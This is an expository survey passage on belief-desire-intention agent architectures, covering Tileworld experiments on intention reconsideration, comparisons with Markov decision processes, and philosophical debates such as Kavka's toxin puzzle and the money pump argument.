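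OASIS, a system for managing arrivals at Sydney airport, got closer to routine use. In 1991, Australian Aviation's *Artificial Intelligence To Aid Airport Traffic Flow* reported that the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute was developing it for Sydney's air traffic controllers, in the hope of reducing delays and their cost. By 1995 it had one agent for each arriving aircraft and several others for shared tasks, such as modeling the wind and deciding the landing order. Up to seventy or eighty agents ran at once. Rao and Georgeff reported that OASIS was receiving live radar data at Sydney in evaluation trials, running alongside the existing arrangements. They gave no figures for its effect on delays, so the trials show that the design could handle realistic traffic data but not that it reduced delays.

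OASIS combined optimization with commitment. The agent in charge of the landing order used a cost function to find the best sequence, given the wind, the runways and the required distance between aircraft. It then kept to that sequence until every aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. Rao and Georgeff contrasted this with classical decision theory, which would require a new calculation after any change in the wind, even if every aircraft could still meet its schedule. The designers included only the most fuel-efficient flight paths in the plans of the agents for individual aircraft, so those agents didn't search through all possible paths.

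Rao and Georgeff also reported that BDI plans made one system easier to maintain. In an air-combat simulator, replacing rules written in FORTRAN with BDI plans cut the time needed to change the pilots' tactics from two months to less than a day. The figure comes from the system's developers and covers only one project, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

PRS is still in use, particularly in robotics. Bordini and colleagues noted in 2020 that systems based on it had recently taken first and second place in robot logistics competitions. They called JACK the BDI platform with the most commercial use.

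### Limits of a plan library

A BDI program can combine its plans in ways that its programmer didn't foresee, but it usually can't create a new plan. If a second trolley blocks the side door, none of the delivery robot's plans applies, and the delivery fails. A person would move the trolley or wait, but the robot could do either only if somebody had written a plan for it.

Rao and Georgeff thought this manageable, because a programmer can begin with plans for the essential situations and add more specific ones later without modifying the old ones. This is only partly true of the delivery robot. Suppose the programmer adds a plan for leaving by the loading bay when both doors are blocked. The robot will never use it after failing at the side door, because recovery plan R requires the side door to be clear. The programmer has to change R as well. Independent plans are easy to add, but plans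 for handling failure often depend on what the other plans can do.

The difficulty grows the longer an agent has to work without supervision. De Silva and colleagues point out that existing methods often rely on the developer to anticipate how goals will interact, which is probably infeasible for an agent that runs for a long time. They also expect robots to need beliefs richer than plain facts, because sensor data are uncertain.

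The agents rarely learn. Even if the main door were blocked every morning for a month, the robot would still try it first each day, unless its belief that the door was blocked carried over from the day before or someone rewrote the plan. Researchers have tried adding machine learning, for example to learn when a plan is suitable, but it isn't part of the standard cycle.

BDI languages are arguably the most common kind of agent programming language, yet their main users seem to be researchers. Part of the reason, according to Bordini and colleagues, who have developed several of these languages, is that developers have to program most of the intelligent choices separately for each application. The languages provide only a way to select ready-made plans and some support for handling failure. For advanced applications, developers often have to change the interpreter's default cycle as well,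 for instance to guarantee a response in time. A company facing this work may see little reason to switch from a mainstream language such as Java.

They also describe a growing belief that people will train intelligent systems instead of programming them, which makes any hand-written approach less attractive. They reply that hand-written plans make behavior more predictable and easier to explain, and they cite evidence that developers work faster and make fewer errors in BDI languages than in mainstream ones. They favor the approach, and their account doesn't draw on the views of developers who considered a BDI language and chose something else. It is still plausible, since the delivery robot needed five plans to handle two doors.

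## When an agent should reconsider its intentions

The delivery robot's program drops an intention only when its plan succeeds or fails, so the robot never stops halfway to the lab to consider whether another errand has become more important. In the 1988 design, the filter override was meant to prompt this kind of reconsideration, but Bratman and colleagues didn't specify what should trigger it. Researchers have since proposed several rules and tested most of them by comparing the scores of simulated agents that followed different rules.

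### A world of tiles and holes

Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, described a simulated robot and a changing, unpredictable world in which to test it. The robot moves around a square grid one cell at a time, pushing tiles past obstacles and into holes. Each hole covers one or more cells and has a point value, which the robot earns by filling every cell with a tile. New holes appear while the robot works. The grid is an abstract version of an office where a robot delivers messages.

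An experimenter can adjust features of the world, such as how fast holes appear, and of the robot, such as how readily it reconsiders its intentions. Pollack and Ringuette expected that the best rule for reconsidering would depend largely on the world.

Their robot followed the 1988 architecture. It chose a hole and the tiles to fill it with, and this choice became its intention. It could simply choose the hole with the most points, or it could compare what Pollack and Ringuette called likely values:

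$$LV(h) = \frac{\mathrm{score}(h)}{\mathrm{dist}(a,h) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} 2\,\mathrm{dist}(h,t_i)}$$

Here $a$ is the robot, $h$ is a hole that takes $n$ tiles, and $t_1$ to $t_n$ are the tiles. The factor of 2 is presumably there because the robot has to walk out to each tile and push it back. Suppose an 8-point hole is 10 steps away and needs one tile, which lies 3 steps from the hole. Its likely value is 8 / (10 + 6) = 0.5. A 6-point hole that is 4 steps away and needs one tile, which lies 1 step from the hole, has a likely value of 6 / (4 + 2) = 1. A robot that looks only at points goes for the first hole, and one that uses likely values goes for the second.

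The override was much simpler. When a new hole appeared, the robot reopened deliberation if

$$\text{points for the new hole} - \text{points for the current hole} > v$$

where $v$ is a number that the experimenter chooses. If $v$ is 1 and the robot is heading for a 7-point hole, a new 9-point hole makes it deliberate and a new 2-point hole doesn't. If $v$ is 3, it ignores both. With $v$ at minus infinity, it deliberates about every new hole. The test takes one subtraction, while deliberation by likely value requires the robot to look up several distances. It also makes mistakes that deliberation wouldn't, since it treats a 9-point hole in the far corner exactly like one next to the robot.

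### Replanning often or rarely

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff simplified the world further by removing the tiles, so that an agent scored by reaching a hole. They measured an agent's effectiveness as its score divided by the maximum possible score, and ran five games for each data point.

They also replaced the override with a schedule. A cautious agent made a new plan after every step, an intermediate agent after four steps, and a bold agent only at the end of its plan. "Bold" and "cautious" therefore describe how long an agent follows a plan before making another, whereas in 1988 they described how it responds to a particular option.

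Some arithmetic shows why the time needed for planning matters so much. Suppose a hole is eight steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and nothing changes on the way. The agents then need this long to get there:

| Time to make one plan | Bold | Replans after four steps | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 16 |
| 4 | 12 | 16 | 40 |

If the hole lasts only 20 time units and planning takes 4, the cautious agent never reaches it. But if the hole vanishes after three steps, the bold agent walks the remaining five steps for nothing, while the cautious agent notices the next time it plans.

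Kinny and Georgeff found that bold agents did best when planning took a long time. When planning was quick, cautious agents caught up with them in fast-changing worlds. Cariani summarizes the study as showing that cautious agents perform best in very fast-changing environments, but this is too strong without the condition that planning is quick.

The most useful result came from a fourth agent, which was bold but also made a new plan as soon as its target vanished. It beat the more cautious agents throughout. This makes sense, because it replans when its plan has become worthless and otherwise keeps walking. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, the ordinary bold agent's behavior is close to blind commitment, and the fourth agent's is close to single-minded commitment. The comparison suggests that which events an agent reacts to can matter more than how often it reconsiders its plan.

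The setup favored this agent, however. Its perception was perfect and took no time, so it knew immediately when its target had gone. A robot that has to drive to a room to check whether a parcel is still there doesn't have this advantage. The agent's plans were also always correct. It pursued only one target at a time, so changing targets couldn't disrupt any other plans. Avoiding such disruption is one of the main reasons Bratman gave for keeping intentions stable.

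### A replication with more to think about

Pollack and her colleagues later repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, using the 1988 filter instead of a replanning schedule. Their robot carried tiles instead of pushing them, burned fuel faster the more it carried, and had to refuel at a gas station. It could also stockpile tiles at certain places. Tiles and holes had shapes, and filling a hole with matching tiles earned more points. The robot now had several kinds of goals, and some ways of achieving each were better than others.

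They tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination, or 7,854 trials in all. Each trial lasted long enough for the robot to move 80,000 units of distance. The least committed robot stopped to weigh every change it perceived, while the most committed one seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan.

More committed robots tended to be more effective. The most committed robot had a higher average score than the least committed one at every rate of change, and the difference was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest rates. Pollack described the difference as "not enormous". Effectiveness stopped improving above a certain level of commitment and stopped declining below a lower one.

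As the world sped up, the advantage of commitment grew, peaked, and then shrank. Pollack explained this by two effects that both increase with the rate of change. Filtering options saves little in a slow world, where few come up and the robot has time to consider them all, and it saves a lot in a faster one. But as the world gets faster still, the robot completes a smaller share of its possible tasks, so each one it passes up matters more.

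The explanation is plausible, but both robots failed at nearly everything in the fastest worlds, and the gap may have shrunk there partly because two scores close to zero can't differ by much.

The committed robot held up better in fast-changing worlds than Kinny and Georgeff's plain bold agent did. One possible reason is that the robot's filter had an override, so it could still consider an option that was important enough.

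### Estimating whether deliberation will pay

In all these experiments the designer chose the agent's rule beforehand. If the right rule depends on how fast the world changes, an agent that moves from a quiet building to a busy one will need a different rule.

Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues (1999), in *Robots with the Best of Intentions*, defined an optimal agent as one that deliberates whenever this would change its intentions, and never when it wouldn't. Like the similar ideal in the 1988 paper, this is a standard for judging agents, not a method. It also ignores the resources that deliberation uses. By this definition, Rosie the repair robot was right to work out that repairing the old tube was slightly better than replacing it, although Bratman and colleagues counted this as wasted thought.

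In 2001 Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, brought the cost back in and let the agent do the estimating. They took over an idea from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who had treated deliberation as an action with a utility of its own. In slightly simplified notation, the estimated value of a piece of deliberation $d$ is

$$\hat U(d) = \big[\hat U(a_d) - \hat U(a_{\mathrm{def}})\big] - TC(|d|)$$

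Here $a_{\mathrm{def}}$ is the next step of the current plan, $a_d$ is the step the agent would take after deliberating, and $TC(|d|)$ is the time cost of deliberating. The agent deliberates if the result is positive and otherwise carries on with its plan. For example, if it expects deliberation to lead to a step worth 6 instead of 4, it should deliberate when the time cost is 1 but not when it is 3.

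The agent doesn't know $a_d$ until it has deliberated, so it has to estimate the benefit from something cheaper. For a Tileworld without tiles, Schut and Wooldridge used the typical rate at which holes appear. Their agent keeps going as long as

$$\mathrm{dist}_{IH} < \frac{\mathrm{avedist}}{\mathrm{newholes}}$$

where $\mathrm{dist}_{IH}$ is the distance to the hole it intends to reach, $\mathrm{avedist}$ is its average distance from all the cells of the grid, and $\mathrm{newholes}$ is the estimated number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated. Suppose the average distance is 10 and the agent estimates that two holes have appeared. It then keeps going if its target is 3 steps away, and reconsiders if the target is 8 steps away, because 10 / 2 = 5. The agent doesn't see when or where holes appear. It only knows how fast they usually do.

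Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive agent with a bold one and a cautious one on a 20-by-20 grid. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps each, with planning times of 0, 1, 2 and 4 steps. They varied the world's rate of change, which is roughly the number of steps the world takes for each step of the agent, from 1 to 80.

When planning took no time, the adaptive agent was the most effective at every rate of change. The bold agent did better than the cautious one up to a rate of about 28, and worse above it. Schut and Wooldridge attribute this to the intuition that one should stick with a plan while the world is unlikely to change. That doesn't explain how replanning could make an agent less effective when planning takes no time.

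As planning became slower, the adaptive agent's lead over the bold one shrank, and at a planning time of 4 the two were about equally effective. Slow planning hurt the cautious agent most. Schut and Wooldridge still judged the adaptive agent better than the bold one, because it moved much less to earn a similar score. Moving less is an advantage only if movement is penalized, and in this world movement didn't affect the score.

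The adaptive agent also reconsidered more often when planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explained that the world changes more during longer planning, which gives the agent reason to replan sooner. But slow planning is also a reason to plan less often, because each plan takes more time. Their general formula includes this time, but the rule they used in Tileworld has no term for it, which may be why the agent's lead disappeared.

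Schut and Wooldridge told the agent how often holes appear and kept that rate fixed within a trial. They planned to let agents learn the rate. Their later, fuller study with Simon Parsons added a version built on Markov decision processes (MDPs). *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, by Simari and Parsons, connected MDPs to intentions more generally.

### A robot that watches its own plan

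An agent can also monitor how its current plan is going, without estimating how much the world has changed. In *Intention reconsideration in theory and practice*, Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues described a robot called Milou that fetches samples of potato crisps from rooms A and B of a food factory and takes them to a lab. One program runs every two seconds and chooses Milou's destinations, while another runs ten times a second and finds the way.

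The navigation program sends two numbers between 0 and 1 to the program above it. *Satisfaction* measures how far Milou has achieved its current intention, and *adequacy* measures how achievable that intention still looks. The upper program deliberates when satisfaction rises or adequacy drops.

In a simulated run, Milou set off for room A because it was nearer, and found the main door closed. Adequacy fell to 0. The navigation program found another way in, but it went through a corridor usually cluttered with boxes, so adequacy rose only to 0.2. The upper program then reversed the order of the errands and sent Milou to B. When Milou returned, the door to A was still closed and adequacy dropped again. With no other errand to do first, the upper program kept the intention and Milou took the corridor.

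Room A was still reachable, so an agent that reconsiders only when a goal has become impossible would have gone through the boxes on the first trip. Milou could respond to a goal that had merely become harder. But the evidence is from one simulated scenario, and Parsons and colleagues called the work preliminary.

They also pointed out that the upper program cannot detect opportunities. If somebody opens a door that offers a shortcut, the current plan is no worse than before, so adequacy doesn't drop and Milou keeps to the longer route.

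### Comparing options on one cheap dimension

In 2024, Cariani proposed a rule that looks for better options instead of failing plans. An agent should reconsider an intention when an incompatible option is much better in at least one respect that the agent can assess at almost no cost. He calls the factors that make an option desirable its *determinants*, and the rule uses only those that the agent already knows or can estimate cheaply:

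$$d_i(\text{alternative}) - d_i(\text{current}) > \tau_{d_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is one such determinant, for example a hole's points or nearness, and $\tau_{d_i}$ is its threshold. Passing any one threshold is enough.

In Cariani's example, a Tileworld agent can fill a 2-point hole 4 tiles away or a 5-point hole 6 tiles away. It deliberates and picks the 5-point hole. Then a 7-point hole appears. The new hole is worth 2 more points, so the agent reconsiders if its threshold for points is below 2. It compares the new hole only with the hole it is heading for, because both are options for the same question, which hole to fill. If the agent has no intention yet on some question, it filters out options for that question until it considers the question in ordinary planning.

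Pollack and Ringuette's override is a special case of this rule in which points are the only determinant. Cariani thinks points alone are too closely tied to one task. Suppose an agent has 99 points, wants to reach 100 as early as possible, and is walking to a 5-point hole when a 1-point hole appears close by. The new hole would get it to 100 sooner, but an agent that compares only points would reject it. If nearness is also a determinant, the agent may reconsider.

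He objects to scheduled replanning because whether to reconsider should depend on what has changed, not on how much time has passed. This is a fair criticism of agents that replan after one step or four, but it doesn't apply to Kinny and Georgeff's most successful agent, which replanned when its target vanished.

Under a more general rule, the agent would compare the overall desirability of the two options. Cariani rejects this rule because deliberation probably consists of comparing overall desirability, so applying the rule would take about as much effort as the deliberation it is supposed to avoid. Agents also often don't know how desirable an option is overall. A parent may know the fees and distance of two schools long before she knows which one she prefers.

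Cariani argues that Schut, Wooldridge and Parsons's choice of average distance and the number of new holes is rather arbitrary, since it leaves out how many points the new holes are worth and how near they are. He also doubts that the method counts as "metareasoning", or reasoning about one's own reasoning, because the agent only runs a basic test on its surroundings. It does count in a loose sense, but so does every rule for reconsidering. This objection to the name doesn't count against the rule's performance. The adaptive agent did at least as well as its rivals in simulation. Nobody has yet shown this for Cariani's agent, and he calls for such tests himself.

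Cariani's positive case relies partly on Bratman, who held that people usually follow habits about when to reconsider rather than deliberating about it, and that following such a habit is reasonable if it generally has good consequences. An artificial agent could likewise react to a few obvious features without deliberating. Cariani adds that these features needn't be the ones that drive its deliberation. An agent could use a rough model of its utility function to decide when to reconsider, and the full function to decide what to do.

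The rule has a weakness that doesn't show up in Tileworld, where holes differ in only a few ways. Ordinary options differ in many ways, and most alternatives are better than the current plan in *some* respect. A traveler who has booked a flight could find a cheaper one, a quieter one, one with more legroom and one that leaves later. If each of these advantages is enough to make him reconsider, he will deliberate nearly as often as an agent with no filter. High thresholds prevent this, but someone has to set a suitable threshold for every determinant, and Cariani gives no method for doing so.

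### A hazard that no cheap signal reveals

Suppose the delivery robot is taking a chemical that reacts violently with water to the lab. That morning, the caretaker sent a notice that he would test the sprinklers in the main corridor at three. The robot has a record of the notice and of what is in the parcel. To see the danger, it would have to combine the two and work out that it will be in the corridor at three. It could also take a side corridor, but that route is longer and would take more time and battery.

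Under Cariani's rule, the robot compares the side corridor with its current route on distance, time and battery. The side corridor is worse on all three, so the robot doesn't reconsider and drives under the sprinklers. The robot has all the information it needs to discover the difference in safety, but that difference isn't a *known* determinant because finding it takes several steps of inference. Cariani accepts this consequence. He writes that unknown determinants should not affect the override, since an agent would get bogged down if it had to work out complex matters just to decide whether to think.

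This is reasonable when little is at stake. Cariani describes a Tileworld in which the agent can see a hole's points only from within 5 steps. It will sometimes walk past a valuable hole 6 steps away and lose a few points. The robot with the parcel, however, could cause a fire. The rule misses both losses in the same way, because it can't account for the size of a loss the agent hasn't worked out.

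Other tests that require little computation have this problem too. Milou's adequacy score would stay high until the water came on, and Kinny and Georgeff's improved bold agent would carry on because its target is still there. But an agent that deliberates after every four steps would still deliberate here, and so would Schut and Wooldridge's agent once it estimated that enough had changed. Neither needs a signal from the hazard itself. Cariani overlooks this advantage of scheduled reconsideration. It helps only if the robot checks notices against its cargo when it deliberates. A robot that only recalculates the shortest route can deliberate at every step and still drive under the sprinklers.

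A designer could add a determinant that takes little computation to check, such as whether there is a notice about a route. The side corridor has none, so it would be better in one respect and the robot would stop to think. The robot would also stop for a notice about fresh paint, which may be acceptable. However, this works only for hazards that the designer has roughly foreseen. For the rest, she could combine Cariani's rule with a full review at fixed intervals, or before the robot enters any area with a dangerous load. The reviews would take time even when nothing was wrong, so she would have to decide how much delay the protection was worth. She couldn't use the simplified Tileworlds to decide this, because the worst that can happen to an agent there is missing a hole.

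## Whether commitment competes with utility maximization or approximates it

Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive agent keeps its plan whenever it estimates that the benefit of further thought wouldn't justify the time. On this view, commitment is a way to get high expected utility with little computation, and a BDI agent approximates an expected-utility maximizer. Other researchers think the two kinds of agent differ in ways that a faster computer wouldn't remove. The answer depends partly on whether "maximizing" means choosing the best act at each moment or choosing the best general way of making decisions.

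### A politician's decision tree

In *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (1991), Rao and Georgeff showed how to convert a decision tree into the belief, goal and intention worlds of their logic. A decision tree is a diagram for calculating expected utility, in which the branches at a decision node are the agent's options, the branches at a chance node are events it doesn't control, and each path ends in a payoff.

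In the example, Phil is a member of the US House of Representatives. He can run for his House seat again, which he is sure to keep, or for the Senate, which he might lose. He could also retire, but he doesn't seriously consider it. Before deciding, he can commission an opinion poll on whether he should switch to the Senate race, and he thinks the probability that a majority will say yes is 0.42. Winning a Senate seat is worth 300 to him, keeping his House seat 200, and losing the Senate race 100.

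Let $p$ be Phil's chance of winning the Senate race if the poll says yes. Standing for the Senate is then worth

$$300p + 100(1-p) = 100 + 200p$$

The Senate race is worth more than 200 when $p$ is above one half. If $p$ were 0.75, for example, it would be worth 250. If Phil then commissioned the poll and stood for the Senate after a yes and the House after a no, he could expect 0.42 × 250 + 0.58 × 200 = 221, which is better than the 200 he would get by staying in the House without a poll.

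Rao and Georgeff convert the tree as follows.

1. Take a chance node and make a copy of the tree for each thing that could happen there. In each copy, remove the node and connect the branch that led to it directly to what follows.
2. Repeat this until no chance nodes are left. Phil ends up with four trees, one for each combination of a yes or no in the poll and a win or loss in the Senate race. They contain only his own choices.
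3. Multiply the probabilities of the chance events that define each tree. The tree with a yes and a win gets 0.42 × $p$. These products become the probabilities of Phil's belief worlds.
4. Attach the payoffs to the paths of his goal worlds. Retirement appears in the belief worlds, because he knows that he could retire, but not in the goal worlds.
5. Apply a decision rule to the original tree, and keep only the paths it selects. These form the intention worlds.

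If Phil maximizes expected value, he forms conditional intentions to stand for the Senate if the poll result is yes and for the House if it is no. Rao and Georgeff also tried maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case. The worst result of a Senate race is worth 100 and the House is worth 200, so Phil intends to stand for the House whether or not a poll is held, and whatever its result.

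They proved that the agent in the converted model intends whatever plan the rule selects in the tree. So for a single decision, an intention can be the stored result of a maximization. But Phil's earlier intentions can change the tree. If he had already decided to stand for the Senate, the tree would contain no House branches. Suppose the poll then came back negative and his chance of winning fell to 0.2. He would continue with a Senate race worth 140, although the House race was worth 200. A maximizer that reconsidered every option would switch to the House race.

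The conversion also needs probabilities and payoffs, which an agent may not have. In their 1995 paper, Rao and Georgeff therefore reduced both to two values, so the agent either believes or desires something or doesn't. Phil's 0.42 probability of a yes becomes only a possibility, and he can no longer calculate whether the Senate race is worth the risk. The simplified logic can still express the conclusions a maximizer reaches by calculation.

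In the 1999 panel discussion with his colleagues, Georgeff repeated the complaint that classical decision theory requires an agent to replan at every change. However, the expected-utility rule ranks acts and doesn't specify how often to calculate the ranking. If thinking counts as an act that can lower utility by taking time, as it did for Russell and Wefald, then carrying on with the old plan can maximize expected utility. Pollack was more conciliatory and thought an agent could apply economists' methods to the options its intentions left open.

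### Plans and policies

Phil faces only two choices. For an agent that acts again and again, the standard model of maximization is a Markov decision process (MDP). Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent* (2004), define one as

$$M = (S, A, T, R, \beta)$$

Here $S$ is a set of states and $A$ a set of actions. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward for that action. The discount factor $\beta$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The process is "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

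A policy assigns an action to every state. One way to find the best policy is value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of how good each state is:

$$U(s) \leftarrow \max_{a \in A}\Big[R(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s' \in S} T(s,a,s')\,U(s')\Big]$$

When the estimates converge, the agent picks the action with the highest bracketed value for each state, so it has done all its deliberating in advance. A BDI agent usually plans only for the course of events it expects. The delivery robot's plan for reaching the lab covers one route, whereas a policy would also specify what to do at every other spot in the building.

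In their 2006 paper, Simari and Parsons gave procedures for translating policies into plans and plans into policies. To get a plan from a policy, they follow the policy from the current state, assuming every action has its most likely result, until they reach a state that is better than its neighbors. That state becomes the intention, and the actions leading to it become the plan.

One way to get a policy from a plan is to assign rising values to the states along the plan's path. If a plan has two actions and its goal has a value of one unit, the starting state gets 1, the next state 2 and the goal state 3. Value iteration then computes values for the remaining states. If something knocks the agent off the path, the policy leads it back, though not always by the best route.

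Simari and Parsons also proved that a BDI agent's plans match an optimal policy if the agent always chooses the intention and the plan with the highest expected utility. That condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. A typical BDI agent chooses an intention before it plans how to achieve it, so it doesn't yet know what resources it will need or how likely it is to succeed. They identified this order as the reason BDI agents have difficulty behaving optimally.

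A policy built from a plan also reflects only the agent's current intention, and may no longer fit once that intention changes. Simari and Parsons could cover the whole agent by working out what it would intend in every possible state, but this would take at least as long as solving the MDP directly. They described the translation as having theoretical rather than practical value.

Even after the translation, an ordinary policy selects actions based only on the state of the world, while a belief-desire-intention agent's actions also depend on its intentions. For example, two robots at the same spot will act differently if one intends to go to the lab and the other to the mailroom. A designer can handle this by counting the intention as part of the state, but this assumes the commitment without explaining why the robot should keep it.

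### What exact maximization costs

The 2004 experiments by Simari and Parsons used the simplified Tileworld, in which an agent scores by reaching a hole. On a grid with $n$ cells to a side, the agent can be in any of $n^2$ positions, and each cell may or may not contain a hole, so the number of states is

$$n^2 \, 2^{n^2}$$

A 3-by-3 grid has 4,608 states, a 4-by-4 grid about a million, and a 5-by-5 grid about 839 million. A 10-by-10 grid has around $10^{32}$. Simari and Parsons report that exact solutions are feasible only up to grids of four or five cells per side. The BDI agent computes nothing in advance and can build a plan in time proportional to the size of the grid.

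Comparing the two approaches on larger grids required approximating the MDP. One kind of approximate agent considered only the nearest one, two or three holes. Another used four solved 4-by-4 grids, overlapped to form a 7-by-7 window that moved with the agent. The BDI agent was Schut's adaptive agent, and each agent played 20 games at each rate of change.

On a 7-by-7 grid, the best MDP agent tracked three holes and scored higher than the BDI agent, even when the BDI agent could replan instantly. Giving the MDP agents extra information about how densely the holes were clustered made them perform worse. Simari and Parsons found this interesting but didn't explain it.

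The order reversed on a 20-by-20 grid, where the BDI agent, now spending two time steps on each plan, did far better than the MDP agents when the world changed slowly. The gap closed in the fastest-changing worlds, where holes disappeared before any agent could reach them. Simari and Parsons later reported the same pattern in *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model* (2011).

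The reversal is good evidence that a committed agent can beat an approximate maximizer when nobody can compute the exact solution. But the moving-window agent could see only three cells in each direction, while the BDI agent could see the whole grid, so part of the BDI agent's advantage came from having more information. Simari and Parsons called their approximations somewhat crude and the work preliminary. Better approximations might have won on the larger grid too.

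These results suggest that commitment is one of several ways to approximate utility maximization. Its advantage came from saving computation and disappeared when the world was small enough for the rival method to work well.

### Do intentions reduce to beliefs and desires?

If an intention is just a combination of beliefs and desires, an expected-utility maximizer already has the components of one. The philosopher Robert Audi proposed such a reduction in 1973. On his account, intending to do something is roughly expecting to do it and wanting to do it more than the alternatives.

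In his 1992 paper, Bratman argued that a plan affects what it is reasonable to do, beyond the beliefs and desires that led to it. In one of his examples, someone has decided to go to the theater instead of a piano concert and discovers at the door that the tickets cost more than he expected. Suppose he would choose the concert if he reconsidered, but the improvement wouldn't be worth the trouble of reconsidering. It is then reasonable for him to go in. Someone with the same beliefs and desires but no plan for the evening has to think about what to do anyway, and could reasonably choose the concert.

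A maximizer can also stick to a plan without reconsidering it, because the time and effort of reconsidering count against its benefits. Bratman considered this explanation incomplete because it leaves out the habits that usually settle whether people reconsider, as well as the benefits of coordination. For example, someone who knows he finishes what he starts can justify the early sacrifices of writing a book.

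Bratman suspected that giving intentions an authority of their own would allow "bootstrapping", in which a person gives himself a reason for a foolish act just by deciding on it. In his account, intentions instead provide "framework reasons", which determine the options a person considers. The force of these reasons depends on how well the whole practice of planning satisfies the person's rational desires. A maximizer could accept this standard too, since it concerns results, but would have to apply it to the practice instead of to each act.

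*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes numerical measures of agency and intention for agents that act in Markov decision processes, meant to help decide who is responsible when an autonomous system causes unintended harm. An investigator can use them to ask whether a system acted intentionally without settling what intentions are made of, even if its program contains nothing labeled an intention. But measuring how purposeful a system's behavior was doesn't show whether it would have stuck to a plan after a better option appeared.

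### Judging habits by their consequences

Bratman's own standard has two levels. A habit of reconsidering plans, or of not reconsidering them, is reasonable if its expected long-term effect on the satisfaction of a person's desires exceeds some threshold, even if another habit would do better. If a reasonable habit leads someone to keep a plan that he had good reason to adopt, then keeping the plan and acting on it are reasonable too.

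Rule utilitarians treat morality in a similar way, judging rules by their consequences and acts by the rules. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected that this leads to "superstitious rule-worship". Suppose a rule of keeping promises has good consequences overall, but breaking a promise made to a dying person on a desert island would do more good. Someone who accepts the rule only for its consequences seems to have no reason to follow it here. Likewise, if the man at the theater can see that the concert is better, even counting the trouble of changing his mind, it is hard to see why a useful habit should keep him in the queue.

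Bratman's answer was to limit what the habits cover. If it is obvious to a person that he would do better to reconsider, and he has no special reason to distrust his judgment, he has to reconsider regardless of his habits. This makes Bratman's planner more like a maximizer, because it knowingly passes up a better option only when it has reason to doubt its judgment. Otherwise, it passes up only better options it hasn't noticed or can't easily evaluate.

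### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle more sharply separates intending from acting. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill but won't kill you. You will get the money before it is time to drink, and you keep it whether or not you drink. Forming the intention seems profitable. But you know that tomorrow you will have no reason to drink, and it is hard to see how you could intend to do something you expect to have no reason to do.

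Edward McClennen, a philosopher who worked on choice over time, changed the test so that a machine also checks whether you are able to carry out the plan, meaning that you won't later reconsider and abandon it. Suppose the money is worth 100 units of utility to you and the illness reduces your utility by 1.

| | Money | Illness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who would drink when the time came | 100 | −1 | 99 |
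| Someone who would refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By the afternoon, the money is either in the bank or not, and drinking can only make things worse by 1. A person who chooses the best act at each moment will refuse to drink. The machine detects this in advance, so she gets nothing.

McClennen recommended "resolute choice", which means adopting the best overall plan and carrying it out even when the remaining steps no longer look worthwhile. He thought Bratman was committed to the same conclusion. Bratman granted that stable plans help people coordinate with their later selves, and the toxin drinker has this kind of coordination problem.

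Bratman disagreed, because by the afternoon refusing is obviously better from then on. The habits he described don't cover this case, so a reasonable person reconsiders. But he made an exception for designers of machines. A person who reflects on both her habits and her acts can't comfortably justify a habit by its consequences while ignoring the consequences of an act. A designer only has to choose the strategy that will work best over the machine's life and build it in. Bratman conjectured that this strategy might sometimes be resolute choice.

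More computing power wouldn't remove the difference the puzzle reveals, since an agent that could evaluate every option instantly would still refuse the toxin and go without the money. The agents differ in whether they judge single acts or whole plans by their consequences. The difference isn't between having intentions and maximizing utility, since Bratman's planner has intentions and also refuses, while the resolute agent earns the highest total. McClennen's test also depends on a device that can predict what someone will do later. No such device exists for people, but an inspector might be able to make similar predictions about a program by reading its code.

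### Exploiting an agent that cannot rank its options

Expected-utility theory requires complete preferences, meaning that for any two outcomes, the agent must prefer one or be indifferent between them. BDI programs seldom have such a ranking, and people often lack one too. Defenders of the theory reply with the money pump argument, which holds that an agent with incomplete preferences may accept each trade in a series that leaves it worse off.

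Suppose a woman has $100 and a ticket to a concert. She can't rank the concert against a play on the same evening, and a difference of $5 either way doesn't help her decide. She prefers more money to less.

1. A dealer offers her a theater ticket in exchange for her concert ticket. She has no preference either way, and accepts.
2. The dealer then offers the concert ticket back for the theater ticket and $5. She doesn't prefer the play with $100 to the concert with $95, and she accepts again.

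She now has the concert ticket and $95, and she prefers what she had at the start. If a $5 difference is never enough to decide her preference, the dealer can take all her money in twenty rounds. This couldn't happen if she were merely indifferent between the concert and the play, because the $5 would then decide it and she would refuse the second trade.

The pump's weakness is that her preferences allow each trade but don't require it. Someone with *circular* preferences, who prefers the play to the concert, the concert to a film and the film to the play, has a reason to pay for every swap. The woman with incomplete preferences can refuse one trade and avoid the loss without going against anything she wants.

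She can do this through resolute choice. When she accepts the theater ticket, she also decides to see the play, which rules out the second trade. In the 1988 architecture, the compatibility filter would reject the dealer's second offer because it conflicts with an evening at the theater, and an override that reacts only to clearly better options would ignore the offer. Bratman's objection to drinking the toxin doesn't apply here, because it isn't obvious that she would do better by changing her plan.

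The protection lasts only as long as the intention does. If a BDI program has only the goal of getting a ticket, its interpreter removes the goal after the first trade. Nothing then prevents the program from accepting the second trade.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has defended a rule that doesn't require a plan. An agent that has turned something down should never later choose anything it likes strictly less. Under this rule, the woman can't accept the concert with $95 in the second trade because she gave up the concert with $100 in the first. She has to remember what she gave up, but she doesn't need to foresee the second offer.

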